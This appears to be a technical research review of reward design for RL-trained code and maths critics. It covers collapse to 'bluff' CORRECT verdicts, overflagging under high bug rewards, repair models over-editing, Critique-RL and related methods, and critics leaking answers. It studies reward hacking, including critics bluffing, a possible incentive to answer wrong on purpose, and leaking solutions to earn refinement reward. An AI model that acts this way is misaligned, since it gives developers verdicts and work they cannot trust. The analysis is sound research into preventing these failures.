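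The reward is $b$ for a CORRECT verdict on any program, $r$ for an accepted counterexample, and zero otherwise. Any counterexample on a correct program therefore gets zero. The researchers had hidden tests that would have exposed wrong CORRECT verdicts, but deliberately left them out of the reward so that each buggy program would represent one whose bugs a developer's tests would miss. They call a CORRECT verdict on a buggy program a bluff, and a BUGGY verdict with a counterexample an attempt.

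### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

On a buggy program, a bluff earns $b$ every time. An attempt earns $r$ if the counterexample works, which happens with probability $p$, so it earns $pr$ on average. The critic should therefore keep reporting bugs if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

GRPO makes this comparison within each group. If $k$ of the $n$ answers to a buggy program are bluffs and the rest are attempts, the expected advantages are

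$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b)$$

When a group contains both kinds of answer, one kind has a positive advantage and the other a negative one, and which kind is positive depends only on whether $pr$ exceeds $b$.

The researchers set $b = 0.3$. After some fine-tuning, the counterexamples from their main model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, worked 73.5% of the time, so the threshold was $r = 0.3/0.735$, or about 0.41.

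Suppose $r$ is 0.388, just below the threshold, and a group of eight answers contains four bluffs, three working attempts and one failed attempt. The average reward is 0.2955, so each bluff has an advantage of 0.0045, each working attempt 0.0925, and the failed attempt −0.2955. GRPO makes the working attempts more likely, but the failed attempt's penalty is slightly larger than their combined advantage, so BUGGY becomes less likely overall.

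The researchers trained the model at several values of $r$, on equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so the class imbalance that made other verifiers reject everything played no part. They then tested it on 337 buggy programs and 337 correct ones:

| $pr/b$ | $r$ | Buggy programs called BUGGY, step 10 | Step 30 | Step 100 | Correct programs called CORRECT, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
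| Before training | – | 66% | – | – | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0.388 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 0.510 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 0.817 | 51% | 70% | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 1.225 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 45% |

Below the threshold, the model was labeling every program CORRECT within 30 steps. Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, behaved similarly, labeling only 3% of buggy programs as buggy after 100 steps at a ratio of 0.95.

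The code results only narrow the threshold to between 0.95 and 2.00, because the runs at 1.25 were still recovering when they ended. Each code run also used a single random seed, and each bug came from changing one place in a working function. Evidence from other tasks is stronger. Across seven combinations of task and model, including one where the safe option was answering "I don't know" to a maths problem, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse.

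The exact threshold also depends on how the algorithm normalizes rewards. The researchers subtracted the group's average reward but, unlike standard GRPO, did not divide by its standard deviation. When every attempt in a group works, the rewards differ only by $r - b$, and dividing by that small spread makes a tiny advantage large. The researchers calculated that the division would lower one model's threshold from about 1 to 0.77, where $r$ equals $b$. They did not train a model that way, so 0.41 is a rough guide for developers using standard GRPO.

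A small reward $f$ for a counterexample that fails would encourage attempts by raising their average reward to $pr + (1-p)f$. But the checker returns the same result for a failed counterexample whether the program is buggy or correct, so the critic would also earn $f$ for false alarms. If $f$ exceeded $b$, false alarms on correct programs would earn more than the right verdict.

### The pull from correct programs

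The comparison between $pr$ and $b$ covers only buggy programs. On a correct program, CORRECT earns 0.3 and BUGGY earns nothing, so GRPO rightly pushes the model towards CORRECT. But the same parameters produce the verdict on every program, so this training also makes the model more likely to answer CORRECT on buggy ones.

The clearest case is a critic that can't tell buggy programs from correct ones at all. If half the programs are buggy, answering BUGGY earns $pr/2$ on average and answering CORRECT earns $b$, so BUGGY pays better only if $pr/b$ is above 2. Real critics have some idea which programs are buggy, and the researchers allow for this with a coupling term, $\kappa$. To a first approximation, one training step makes a bug report more likely only if

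$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_{\text{correct}}}{W_{\text{buggy}}}$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate of counterexamples, weighted towards programs on which the model's verdict still varies. The two $W$ terms measure how much the verdict varies on each kind of program. A program that the model calls BUGGY with probability $h$ adds $h(1-h)$, which is 1/4 when $h = 1/2$ and 0 when the verdict never changes. The coupling $s$ measures how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy programs.

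The researchers measured $s$ from the models' gradients before training and found 0.89 for the coding model and 0.99 for Phi, so training on a correct program would shift the verdict on buggy programs almost as much as training on a buggy one. With these values, bug reports should increase from the first step only if $pr/b$ is above about 2.1, close to the threshold of 2 for a critic that can't tell buggy programs from correct ones.

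This explains why the run at 1.25 fell to 0% before it recovered. At first, the effect of correct programs outweighed the higher reward for finding bugs. As the model came to give nearly the same answer every time on correct programs, $W_{\text{correct}}$ shrank and that effect weakened, leaving only the comparison of the ratio with 1. The model could recover from 0% because the test counts only its most likely answer, while training samples answers at random and can still occasionally produce BUGGY. Phi at the same ratio fell to 7% and had climbed back to 49% by step 200.

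At step 30, the model flagged no buggy programs in either the 1.25 run or the 0.95 run, but only the 1.25 run later recovered. A developer who stopped that run at step 30 would have concluded that the reward had failed.

To test the explanation, the researchers removed the correct programs from training at a ratio of 1.25, and the dip disappeared. The model called 92% of buggy programs buggy at step 10, compared with 26% in the ordinary run, and 100% by step 20. But the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to 42% at step 10, 2% at step 20 and 0% at step 30. With no correct programs in training, BUGGY was always the right verdict, and nothing discouraged the model from giving it to every program.

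### A race between better attempts and more bluffs

A critic that starts slightly below the threshold can still escape collapse, because training also changes $p$. In the group of eight described earlier, GRPO made BUGGY less common but reinforced the counterexamples that worked. If $p$ rises above $b/r$ while the model still makes attempts, an attempt starts to earn more reward than a bluff and the trend reverses. If attempts disappear first, the checker has no counterexamples to reward.

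The researchers studied this race in Datalog, a simple logic language, where they could generate as many problems as they needed. Each problem consists of facts, rules and a goal, and the model must decide whether the goal follows from the facts and rules. It can answer DERIVABLE, which corresponds to CORRECT and earns $b = 0.6$ without a valid proof. It can also answer UNDERIVABLE and give a list of everything that follows, which a program can check. On problems whose proofs were two steps deep, the model's lists were valid 77% of the time before training.

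The comparison condition was a lottery that gave the answer UNDERIVABLE a reward of $r$ with probability equal to the model's starting success rate, whether or not the list was valid. The lottery and the checker gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker's average reward rose as the lists improved. This is a sharper control than fully random rewards because it removes only the link between quality and reward.

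At a ratio of 0.95, accuracy on underivable problems fell to between 6% and 48% in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate rose to about 0.86, above the 0.81 needed to break even. All four lottery runs collapsed to 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five checked runs survived, two ended in between and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

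By the end of training at 0.95, the model's attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's. Only about one of those points came from skipping harder problems. The researchers checked this by measuring how well the original model did on the same problems.

The race helps only close to the threshold. At a ratio of 0.80, every checked run collapsed, and at 0.93 one of two survived. The pull toward answering DERIVABLE, which is correct on derivable problems, makes attempts scarce before the checker has had time to improve them. On harder problems with three-step proofs, the researchers simulated the outcome at a ratio of 0.92 and recorded their prediction before running anything. The simulation gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs recovered, though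 they ended between 20% and 47%, and the three lottery runs ended at almost zero.

The researchers did not run the lottery on code, and both code models collapsed at 0.95, so they have not shown that a bug finder can avoid collapse. Avoiding it may be harder on code, since the model began reporting fewer bugs within about 20 steps.

### Paying too much for bugs

Setting $r$ very high to clear the threshold can make a model flag correct programs as well as buggy ones. At a ratio of 3, the coding model ended up flagging 93% of buggy programs and Phi 87%. But the share of correct programs that the coding model called correct fell from 80% to 13% within 40 steps and ended at 45%. For Phi, it fell from 74% to 30% and ended at 52%. At a ratio of 2, both shares ended near where they began, at 79% and 78%.

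BUGGY is never rewarded on a correct program, so something else must have caused the false alarms. The researchers attribute them to the same coupling, working in the other direction. Each working counterexample pushes the model towards BUGGY on all programs, and if the reward for it is large enough, this outweighs the push towards CORRECT from the correct programs. From the measured couplings, they estimate that this begins at a ratio of about 2.2. On code, this leaves almost no room between 2.1, the ratio at which bug reports increase from the start, and 2.2, where false alarms start to increase too.

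Uncertainty gives the critic a more direct reason to flag correct programs. If it thinks a program has probability $q$ of being buggy, BUGGY earns $qpr$ on average and CORRECT earns $b$, so BUGGY pays better whenever

$$q > \frac{b}{pr}$$

At $r = 1.25$, the critic should flag a program only if it is at least 80% likely to be buggy. The threshold falls to 50% at $r = 2$ and 33% at $r = 3$. Raising $r$ therefore means the critic needs less evidence to flag a program, even if its verdicts on different programs don't affect each other.

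Even at a ratio of 3, a critic earns more by judging programs accurately than by flagging them all. On an even mix of programs, a critic that judges every program correctly earns 0.60 on average, one that always says BUGGY earns 0.45, and one that always says CORRECT earns 0.30. That may be why the share of correct programs called correct began to rise again after step 40. The runs ended at step 100, so it isn't clear how far the share would have recovered.

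A critic like this would be a poor code reviewer. If one program in ten is buggy, and the critic flags 93% of buggy programs and 55% of correct ones, only about 16% of the programs it flags are buggy. The checker would reject the false alarms, because no counterexample on a correct program is valid, but it needs a reference solution, which a developer with new code doesn't have.

Training on equal numbers of right and wrong items doesn't rule out such a rise in false alarms. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a model to judge mathematical statements, using matched true and false versions and rewarding only its verdict. The share of true statements it rejected rose from 38.5% to 51.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the original model gave no readable verdict on 38% of all statements. If those were spread evenly between true and false statements, the original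 model rejected about 62% of the true statements it did judge, and training would have lowered the rate of false alarms.

### Generous, then cut

The race suggests a way to train at a ratio that would normally cause collapse. The researchers call the schedule "generous, then cut":

1. Train with the checker at a ratio well above 1, so that the model keeps making attempts and its success rate rises.
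2. Measure the new success rate, $p_t$. Once $p_t r/b$ is above 1 at the lower value of $r$, cut the payment to that value.

On two-step Datalog problems, they trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95. By then the success rate had risen from 0.77 to 0.87, so the actual ratio for the trained model was 1.06. Over the next 100 steps, the model answered between 89% and 99% of underivable problems correctly. Bluffs rose back to about 8% of its answers, then became rare again because checked attempts earned more.

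On three-step problems, a model trained from the start at 0.92 ended at 20% to 47%. Another model first trained on a more generous reward, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. It then trained with the same rewards as the first model and ended at 78% to 82%, never falling below 67% in three runs.

The checker mattered in the generous phase. When the researchers ran that phase with the lottery, the success rate stayed at 0.76. After the cut, the model fell to 29% but ended at 83%. Its recovery from a ratio of 0.93 suggests that the condition in the second step may be stricter than necessary. But this is a single run, and all tests of the schedule at a given depth started from the same generously trained model.

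The researchers did not test the schedule on code, where it would be harder to use. A generous phase at a ratio of 3 would teach the critic to flag correct programs, although the later cut might reduce that. The generous reward for three-step problems went only to answers with valid proofs or lists, and it has no equivalent for programs because nothing can prove a CORRECT verdict.

### The truth is still readable after a collapse

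A critic that calls every program correct may have lost the ability to spot bugs, or may only have stopped reporting them. The researchers tried to determine which had happened on the two-step Datalog problems using a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. They trained the probe before reinforcement learning to separate derivable from underivable problems, then applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed.

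The probe still ranked underivable problems below derivable ones, with a ranking score between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But the scores of underivable problems had moved so far towards "derivable" that the probe's original cut-off misclassified 55% to 98% of them. So the collapsed models still represented the difference between the two kinds of problem, even though they answered DERIVABLE to nearly all of them.

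This should make a collapsed critic easier to repair, since the information survives even though the verdicts no longer use it. However, the probe was 99% accurate on the starting model, which had just learned to solve these problems and was nearly always right. Small code models flagged only about two thirds of bugs before training, so they have less information to preserve. The researchers did not probe the small models.

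### Repair models that edit correct code

A model that repairs programs implicitly labels each line it changes as buggy, and a reward can teach it to change too many lines. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained repair models on 5,274 programs, each with a bug in one line. The usual reward for program repair is 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Because every training program was broken, returning one unchanged always earned 0.

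They then gave the model 200 correct programs to repair. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model returned 30.8% of them unchanged. After training on the test reward, it returned 20.5%. On a larger set of 1,512 correct programs, the same thing happened at all three sizes they tried:

| Model size | Before training | Test reward only | Test reward and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
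| 9 billion | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 27 billion | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |

The test reward made unnecessary edits more common, but not more destructive. The share of correct programs that failed their tests after the model edited them fell slightly for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 19.3% to 17.8%, and by more for the 9-billion-parameter model. Unneeded changes still take up a reviewer's time, and the tests might miss some of the damage.

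The prompt also encouraged edits by labelling each program "Buggy code" and instructing the model to fix the bugs. With a neutral prompt to check for bugs first, every model left far more correct programs unchanged. The models trained on tests alone were still the worst at each size. The 4-billion-parameter one left 51.4% of correct programs unchanged, compared with 68.3% for the original model.

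The F1 reward in the last column scores the model's edits as well as whether the repaired program passes its tests. For each bug, Zhan and colleagues replaced the corresponding fix in the reference repair with the model's edit and ran the tests. Recall is the share of bugs that the model's edits repaired, and precision is roughly the share of edited lines that the repair needed. Passing the tests made up two thirds of the total reward's weight, and F1 made up one third. Training never included a correct program, but editing a line that worked now lowered the reward. At 4 billion parameters, the average number of edited lines fell from 13.8 with the test reward to 3.0 with the F1 reward, and about as many repaired programs passed their tests.

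The larger model's restraint is less reassuring, because the whole gain came from reaching the limit on its reasoning length more often, before it had settled on a bug. After training with F1, the 9-billion-parameter model kept proposing and rejecting possible bugs until it reached the limit on 99% of correct programs, compared with about half for the original model. It left 52% of programs unchanged when it reached the limit and 14% when it stopped earlier, while the original model left 55% and 18% unchanged. The smaller model did improve among the programs where it reached the limit, leaving 63% unchanged, up from 46%.

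Adding correct programs to the training data prevented more unnecessary edits. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 correct programs to the 5,274 buggy ones, and on the correct programs they rewarded the model for passing the tests and changing as few lines as possible. The models then left 73.7% of correct programs unchanged at 4 billion parameters and 71.8% at 9 billion, and damaged only 7.9%. They repaired slightly fewer buggy programs than the models trained on tests alone, 50.6% instead of 55.1% at 4 billion parameters and 61.3% instead of 63.9% at 9 billion.

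## Critique-RL: critics that become too timid or too aggressive

A critic that only comments on answers can still persuade the answering model to abandon a correct one, or let a mistake stand by not objecting. A refinement reward, which depends on whether the revised answer is correct, should discourage both. Xi and colleagues found that critics trained on such rewards still drifted towards one fault or the other, depending on how much they were rewarded for fixing a wrong answer compared with leaving a correct one alone.

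### Three ways to reward a revision

Xi and colleagues first experimented with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They trained one copy of the model to solve problems and to revise its solutions in response to critiques, then froze it so that later training changed only the critic. They started by training the critic to imitate critiques from another version of the same model, selected by whether those critiques had led to correct revisions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting critic.

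Let $z$ be 1 if the first answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $z'$ be the same for the revised answer. Xi and colleagues tried three rewards:

$$r_{\text{final}} = z', \qquad r_{\text{change}} = z' - z, \qquad r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z=0 \text{ and } z'=1 \\ 0.2 & \text{if } z=1 \text{ and } z'=1 \\ 0 & \text{if } z'=0 \end{cases}$$

The final-answer reward gives credit for a correct revision, whether or not the original answer was correct. The change reward is 1 when the revision fixes a wrong answer and −1 when it breaks a correct one. The correction reward is five times as large for fixing a wrong answer as for keeping a correct one.

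With the final-answer and change rewards, the answering model broke fewer of its correct answers as training went on, but it fixed hardly any more of its wrong ones. Xi and colleagues call these critics conservative because they encouraged the answering model to leave its answers alone. The correction reward produced an aggressive critic, which led the answering model to fix more wrong answers but also to keep abandoning correct ones. Accuracy after revision was unsatisfactory with both kinds of critic.

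This drift would also explain why, under all three rewards, the critics' verdicts improved on one kind of answer and worsened on the other. A critic that becomes more likely to approve, or to object, shows this pattern if it gets no better at telling the two kinds apart.

### The same critics on 100 answers

Suppose the answering model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are correct. (Qwen2.5-3B got 66% of the GSM8K test problems right without a critic.) A critic that approves everything changes nothing. A critic that objects to everything gets 10 of the 30 wrong answers fixed and 15 of the 70 correct ones broken. The table adds a critic that objects only to wrong answers and gets the same 10 fixed:

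| Critic | Fixed | Broken | Final-answer reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 14 |
| Objects to everything | 10 | 15 | 65 | −5 | 21 |
| Objects only to wrong answers | 10 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 24 |

The critic that approves everything scores higher than the one that objects to everything under the final-answer reward, but lower under the correction reward. The accurate critic scores highest under all three rewards. But under the correction reward, a critic that objects to everything gains little by learning to leave correct answers alone, since its total rises only from 21 to 24.

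The final-answer and change columns always differ by 70, the number of first answers that were correct. The critic can't influence that number, because the first answer exists before the critic writes anything. If training compares critiques of the same answer, as GRPO does, the two rewards give every critique the same advantage, which explains why both produced timid critics.

A critic that is unsure about an answer faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Say it thinks the answer has probability $p$ of being correct. An objection gets a wrong answer fixed with probability $g$ and a correct one broken with probability $d$. Objecting then earns more than approving if

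$$(1-p)\,g > v\,p\,d$$

where $v$ is the cost of breaking a correct answer relative to the value of a fix. It is 1 for the final-answer reward and 0.2 for the correction reward. In the example, $g$ is 1/3 and $d$ is about 0.21, so the critic should object when $p$ is below 0.61 under the final-answer reward, and below 0.89 under the correction reward. A critic that can't judge answers at all would put $p$ at 0.7 for every one of them. It would approve everything under the first of these thresholds and object to everything under the second.

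Better judgement would increase either reward, so it is less obvious why the critics didn't acquire it. Xi and colleagues suggest that rewards based on the answering model's responses don't account for the critic's ability to judge. In the example, 20 of the 30 wrong answers stay wrong whatever the critic says, and 55 of the 70 correct answers stay correct even if the critic objects. The verdict therefore affects the reward on only 25 of the 100 answers. On the other 75, the critic gets the same reward whether its verdict is true or false.

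### A refinement reward that did better on code

An earlier method, CTRL, used the final-answer reward with more success. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic of computer programs with a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all its tests. On a set of hard programming problems, the answering model's first attempts passed 7.88% of the time. With feedback from a critic trained only by imitation, the model fixed 3.52% of all programs and broke 3.03%, a net gain of about half a percentage point. With feedback from the critic trained by reinforcement learning, it fixed 4.73% and broke only 0.85%, which raised the pass rate to 11.76%.

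Nearly two thirds of that improvement came from breaking fewer correct programs, which is also what the final-answer reward did best for Xi and colleagues, but fixes increased as well. Because 92% of the programs were wrong, a critic that approved everything would have missed almost all of the available reward, whereas on GSM8K it could already get about two thirds. The critic was also about ten times the size of the one in the GSM8K experiments, so the mix of right and wrong answers may not fully explain the difference. The trade-off in judgement did appear in a milder form when Xie and colleagues scored the critic's verdicts on passing and failing programs separately. Reinforcement learning raised one F1 score from 41.3 to 45.0 and lowered the other from 95.5 to 93.2.

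### Paying for the verdict first

Critique-RL, the method that Xi and colleagues propose, splits training into two stages. In stage one the critic earns only the verdict reward, and the answering model's revisions don't count. In stage two it maximises the average of

$$r_{\text{final}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{verdict}} - \beta_2\, \mathrm{KL}$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term is the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is now the stage-one critic. It discourages the critic from losing the judgement it learned in stage one, and the verdict reward still rewards that judgement directly.

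In the example, the verdict reward gives credit for a correct objection even when the answering model can't fix the answer. With $\beta_1 = 0.2$, the accurate critic scores 100 and the critic that approves everything scores 84, so the gap grows from 10 to 16. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, it grows to 37. The paper gives both values, 0.2 in its main description and 0.9 in an appendix, so it isn't clear how much weight the verdict had in the main results.

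Stage one mostly improved judgement. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdicts went from 66.5% to 78.7% correct over 500 steps, while accuracy after revision rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. Stage two then raised accuracy after revision to 48.6% and verdict accuracy to 82.8%. Xi and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method:

| Version | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
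|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 | 82.8 | 56.7 | 69.9 |
| No stage one | 47.6 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| No stage two | 45.9 | 78.7 | 54.7 | 68.2 |
| Stage two without verdict reward or KL term | 47.3 | 77.7 | 53.5 | 61.6 |
| Stage two with change reward | 48.2 | 82.6 | 53.9 | 68.4 |
| Stage two with correction reward | 47.7 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 68.4 |

The clearest evidence against using a refinement reward alone comes from AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. Without the verdict reward and the KL term, stage two lowered verdict accuracy from 68.2% after stage one to 61.6%. Xi and colleagues removed both at once, so the result doesn't show which of them prevents the drop. With both present, even the correction reward, which had made critics aggressive when used alone, led to a drop of only about a point on MATH.

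Smaller differences in the table are hard to trust. The change reward should train the critic exactly as the final-answer reward does, yet accuracy after revision was 2.8 points lower with it on AQuA. If that gap is chance, the losses from dropping either stage on AQuA, 2.8 and 2.0 points, could be chance too. In the appendix, Xi and colleagues varied three settings slightly on GSM8K. Their chosen value gave the best result each time, 75.9%, while the six neighbouring runs averaged 74.5%. The headline run was probably a little lucky, though 74.5% is still well above the 70.6% they got with CTRL.

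*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design a few months earlier. Its critic also earns 1 for a right verdict. It earns a refinement reward, the share of eight revisions that are correct, only when it has correctly called a wrong answer wrong. A timid critic therefore gets no refinement reward for approving correct answers, and an aggressive one loses the verdict reward on every correct answer it objects to. If the two rewards have equal weight, the critic that approves everything in the example earns 70, the one that objects to everything earns 40 and the accurate one earns 110.

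A verdict reward can itself teach a critic to give the same verdict every time if most of the solutions it sees are right or most are wrong, so Tang and colleagues kept at most one right and one wrong solution to each problem. They trained the critic on verdicts alone for 600 steps, then added the refinement reward for another 300, mainly because generating revisions takes a lot of compute. To test the refinement reward, they gave another critic the same 300 extra steps on verdicts only. The refinement reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points on three sets of competition problems.

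A critic also needs to do more than give correct verdicts. After training by imitation, the share of correct verdicts from a 14-billion-parameter critic rose from 51.8% to 80.6% on one of these competitions, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often gave vague suggestions or restated the problem.

### What the 9.02% gain is measured against

Xi and colleagues report that Critique-RL gives Qwen2.5-7B a gain of 9.02 percentage points on the kinds of problem it trained on and 5.70 on others. Both gains are for the revised answers, measured against the answering model's results without a critic. The first is the average of 12.66 on MATH, 12.05 on GSM8K and 2.36 on AQuA. The second is the average of 9.4 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and 2.0 on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems from several sciences.

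Critique-RL has a smaller advantage over CTRL, a critic trained on the final-answer reward alone. On the same tests, it beat CTRL by an average of 3.90 points on familiar kinds of problem and 2.45 on the others, where nearly all of the difference came from SVAMP. The gap in verdict accuracy was much larger. On MATH, Critique-RL's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for CTRL.

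Comparing results with and without a critic also attributes to the critic any gain the answering model gets from a second attempt. Kim and colleagues measured that gain on writing tasks scored out of 100. Their answering model improved by 0.97 points when it revised with no critique, 1.01 with a generic critique, 0.55 with a critique written for a different answer, and 2.78 with a critique of its own answer. About a third of the 2.78-point improvement would therefore have happened without the critic.

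One of Xi and colleagues' tests suggests that the second attempt accounts for a larger share of the improvement. They paired their critics with a stronger answering model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which got 21.6% of TheoremQA right at first. CTRL's verdicts on those answers were right 21.3% of the time, and a critic that approved everything would have scored 21.6%. CTRL can't have rejected more than about 27% of the wrong answers, and probably rejected hardly any. The answering model still improved by 7.4 points after reading CTRL's critiques, compared with 8.8 points for Critique-RL, whose verdicts were right 51.1% of the time. Some of CTRL's critiques may have helped despite a wrong verdict, but most of the improvement seems to come from the second attempt. Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of CTRL's timidity, because the critic trained only by imitation was right just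 24.4% of the time.

The final-answer reward credits the critic when a wrong answer becomes right, even if the critique misjudged the answer. Xi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check 600 Critique-RL critiques that preceded such a correction. It judged that 96.2% had reached the correct verdict and 93.3% were of high quality. The 3.8% with the wrong verdict, about 23 critiques, would still earn the full reward. The sample includes only successful corrections, so it can't show how often the critic's advice fails. A critic could also earn the reward by writing out the corrected answer, and checking the verdict wouldn't catch that.

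Kim and colleagues try to reward critics only for improvement that the critique caused. Their reward, TAIScore, is a score from 1 to 10 that a language model gives after reading the question, first answer, critique and revision. The score is based on whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the answering model acted on it and whether that aspect of the answer got better. Critics trained this way improved revisions by 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for critics rewarded only for the quality of the revision and 1.90 for critics rewarded only for the critique. This method suits writing and research reports, which have no answer key, but it reintroduces a judge model whose scores the critic can learn to exploit.

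*ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in images with text, handles unhelpful advice more simply. Its critic earns one reward for scoring right answers high and wrong ones low, and another for feedback that improves a frozen model's answers. Feedback that produces no visible improvement counts as neutral, so the critic gains nothing from generic advice.

### ReCrit, where the reward trains the model under criticism

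*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar reward to the model that receives the critique, rather than the one that writes it. The model answers a multiple-choice science question, reads a stock comment and answers again. The comments oppose the answer, support it or ask neutrally for a check ("Can you verify your reasoning?"). None contains scientific information, so the model has to decide for itself whether its answer was wrong.

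The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward | Xu and colleagues' name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 | Correction |
| Right | Right | +0.6 | Robustness |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 | Sycophancy |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 | Boundary |

Breaking a correct answer lowers the reward by 1.6, from +0.6 to −1.0, while fixing a wrong one raises it by 1.1. These weights encourage caution, unlike the correction reward. If a developer used them to train a critic, the critic that approves everything in the example would get a reward of 39, the one that objects to everything 26, and the accurate one 50.

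On a 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over three science benchmarks, rewarding only the final answer produced almost no net gain from the comments. The model fixed 3.89% of its answers after the comment and broke 3.72%. With a reward that distinguished the four transitions between right and wrong answers, it fixed 7.54% and broke 3.33%. Tuning the weights and concentrating training on the second answer reduced broken answers to 1.68%, below the untrained model's 2.68%.

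The complete system adds a separately trained model that produces a final answer from the candidates. With this addition, the share of fixes rose to 13.54% and the share of broken answers rose to 4.58%. Accuracy after the comment was 55.59%, up from 45.40% for the untrained model, but the complete system broke more correct answers than the untrained model did on every benchmark and at both model sizes that Xu and colleagues tested.

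The weights also give a model a reason to get its first answer wrong on purpose, because correcting a wrong answer earns 1.0 while being right both times earns 0.6. Xu and colleagues limit this incentive by applying most of the training signal to the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell by 1.3 points on average for their 4-billion-parameter model and rose by 1.3 for the 9-billion one, so there is no clear sign that either model learned to answer wrongly on purpose.

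The size of the penalty for staying wrong also mattered. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of fixes from 3.48% to 5.09%. At 0.4, fixes dropped sharply and the model abandoned more of its correct answers.

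## Critics that give the corrected answer instead of a critique

Under a refinement reward, a critic that can solve the problem doesn't need to explain what is wrong with the answer. It can write out the solution, and the answering model only has to copy it. Suppose the critic can solve a share $s$ of the problems the answering model got wrong, the answering model copies a solution correctly with probability $c$, and a description of the fault leads to a correct revision with probability $g$. Leaking the answer then earns more whenever

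$$s\,c > g$$

If the critic can solve half of these problems, and the answering model copies a leaked answer correctly 95% of the time and fixes a third of the faults described to it, then leaking the answer earns an average reward of 0.475 and describing the fault earns 0.33. If the critic can solve only one problem in ten, describing the fault earns more. A refinement reward therefore encourages leakage mainly on problems the critic can usually solve.

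Accuracy after revision rises whether the critic describes the error or gives the corrected answer, but the corrected answer is much less useful to a person. A person told that a loop skips the last item can check the loop, but a person given a replacement program has to review it from scratch or trust the critic, and learns nothing about the fault in the original. A critic that gives answers instead of critiques also can't help with problems it can't solve, which are where people most need a critic.

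Critics had an incentive to supply the corrected answer before anyone trained them on test results. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a small critic to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. For summaries and plans of everyday tasks, they rewarded the critic according to how many words and phrases GPT-3's revised text shared with a reference text, so a critique that supplied the reference's wording would have scored well. They point out that a helpful critique need not reproduce the whole answer, but their reward didn't depend on whether the critique did so.

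Their third task, sorting words alphabetically, shows that leakage can be hard to define. One generated critique reads "The word mug is missing." This accurately describes the error, and it also gives GPT-3 nearly everything it needs to correct the list.

### CTRL's ban on direct solutions

CTRL, the code critic whose refinement reward mostly reduced the number of correct programs broken, had instructions not to leak. Its prompt says "Do NOT provide direct solutions" and asks for an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. Xie and colleagues trained it in two stages:

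1. They ran each program on its tests and turned the results into a hint. For a program that passed some tests, the hint gave a failing input with the expected and actual outputs. For one that failed them all, it recommended asking for a fresh start. The model wrote critiques with the hint in view, and the team discarded any that mentioned it. The critic then learned to write the remaining critiques without seeing the hints.
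2. They trained the critic on its refinement reward with GRPO, using eight critiques of each program.

The ban remained in the prompt during the second stage, but the reward did not enforce it, so a critique that contained a complete working program would have earned full reward. The critic could write up to 768 tokens, enough for many short programs.

With the trained critic, the pass rate on the hard programming problems was 11.76% after one round and 16.24% after five. On two easier sets of problems, a single round raised the pass rate by less, from 30.54% to 33.21% and from 77.83% to 78.84%. Xie and colleagues do not report how many critiques contained a solution, but they print three critiques from the trained critic. None contains code, though two nearly give a solution in words.

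In one problem, numbers are arranged in a circle, and the program has to decide whether a list of "equal" and "not equal" relations between neighbours is consistent. According to the critique, the program mishandles the point where the circle closes. The critique then gives a different method, which is to group the positions joined by "equal" and check that no "not equal" pair falls inside a group. This is a complete algorithm, so the answering model only has to turn it into code.

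The other critique is worse, because its advice works even though part of its diagnosis is false. The task is to count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that contain at most $k$ zeros or at most $k$ ones. The program counts each kind correctly and adds the two totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both conditions. The critique mentions this overlap but also falsely claims that the program misses some substrings. It then recommends checking every substring with nested loops. A program written that way would be correct whatever was wrong with the original, so the refinement reward would not penalise the false claim.

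It would also be slower. On one benchmark, 16.61% of programs revised with CTRL's critiques timed out, compared with 10.54% of the first attempts. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions, but advice to replace a fast method with a brute-force one could also contribute.

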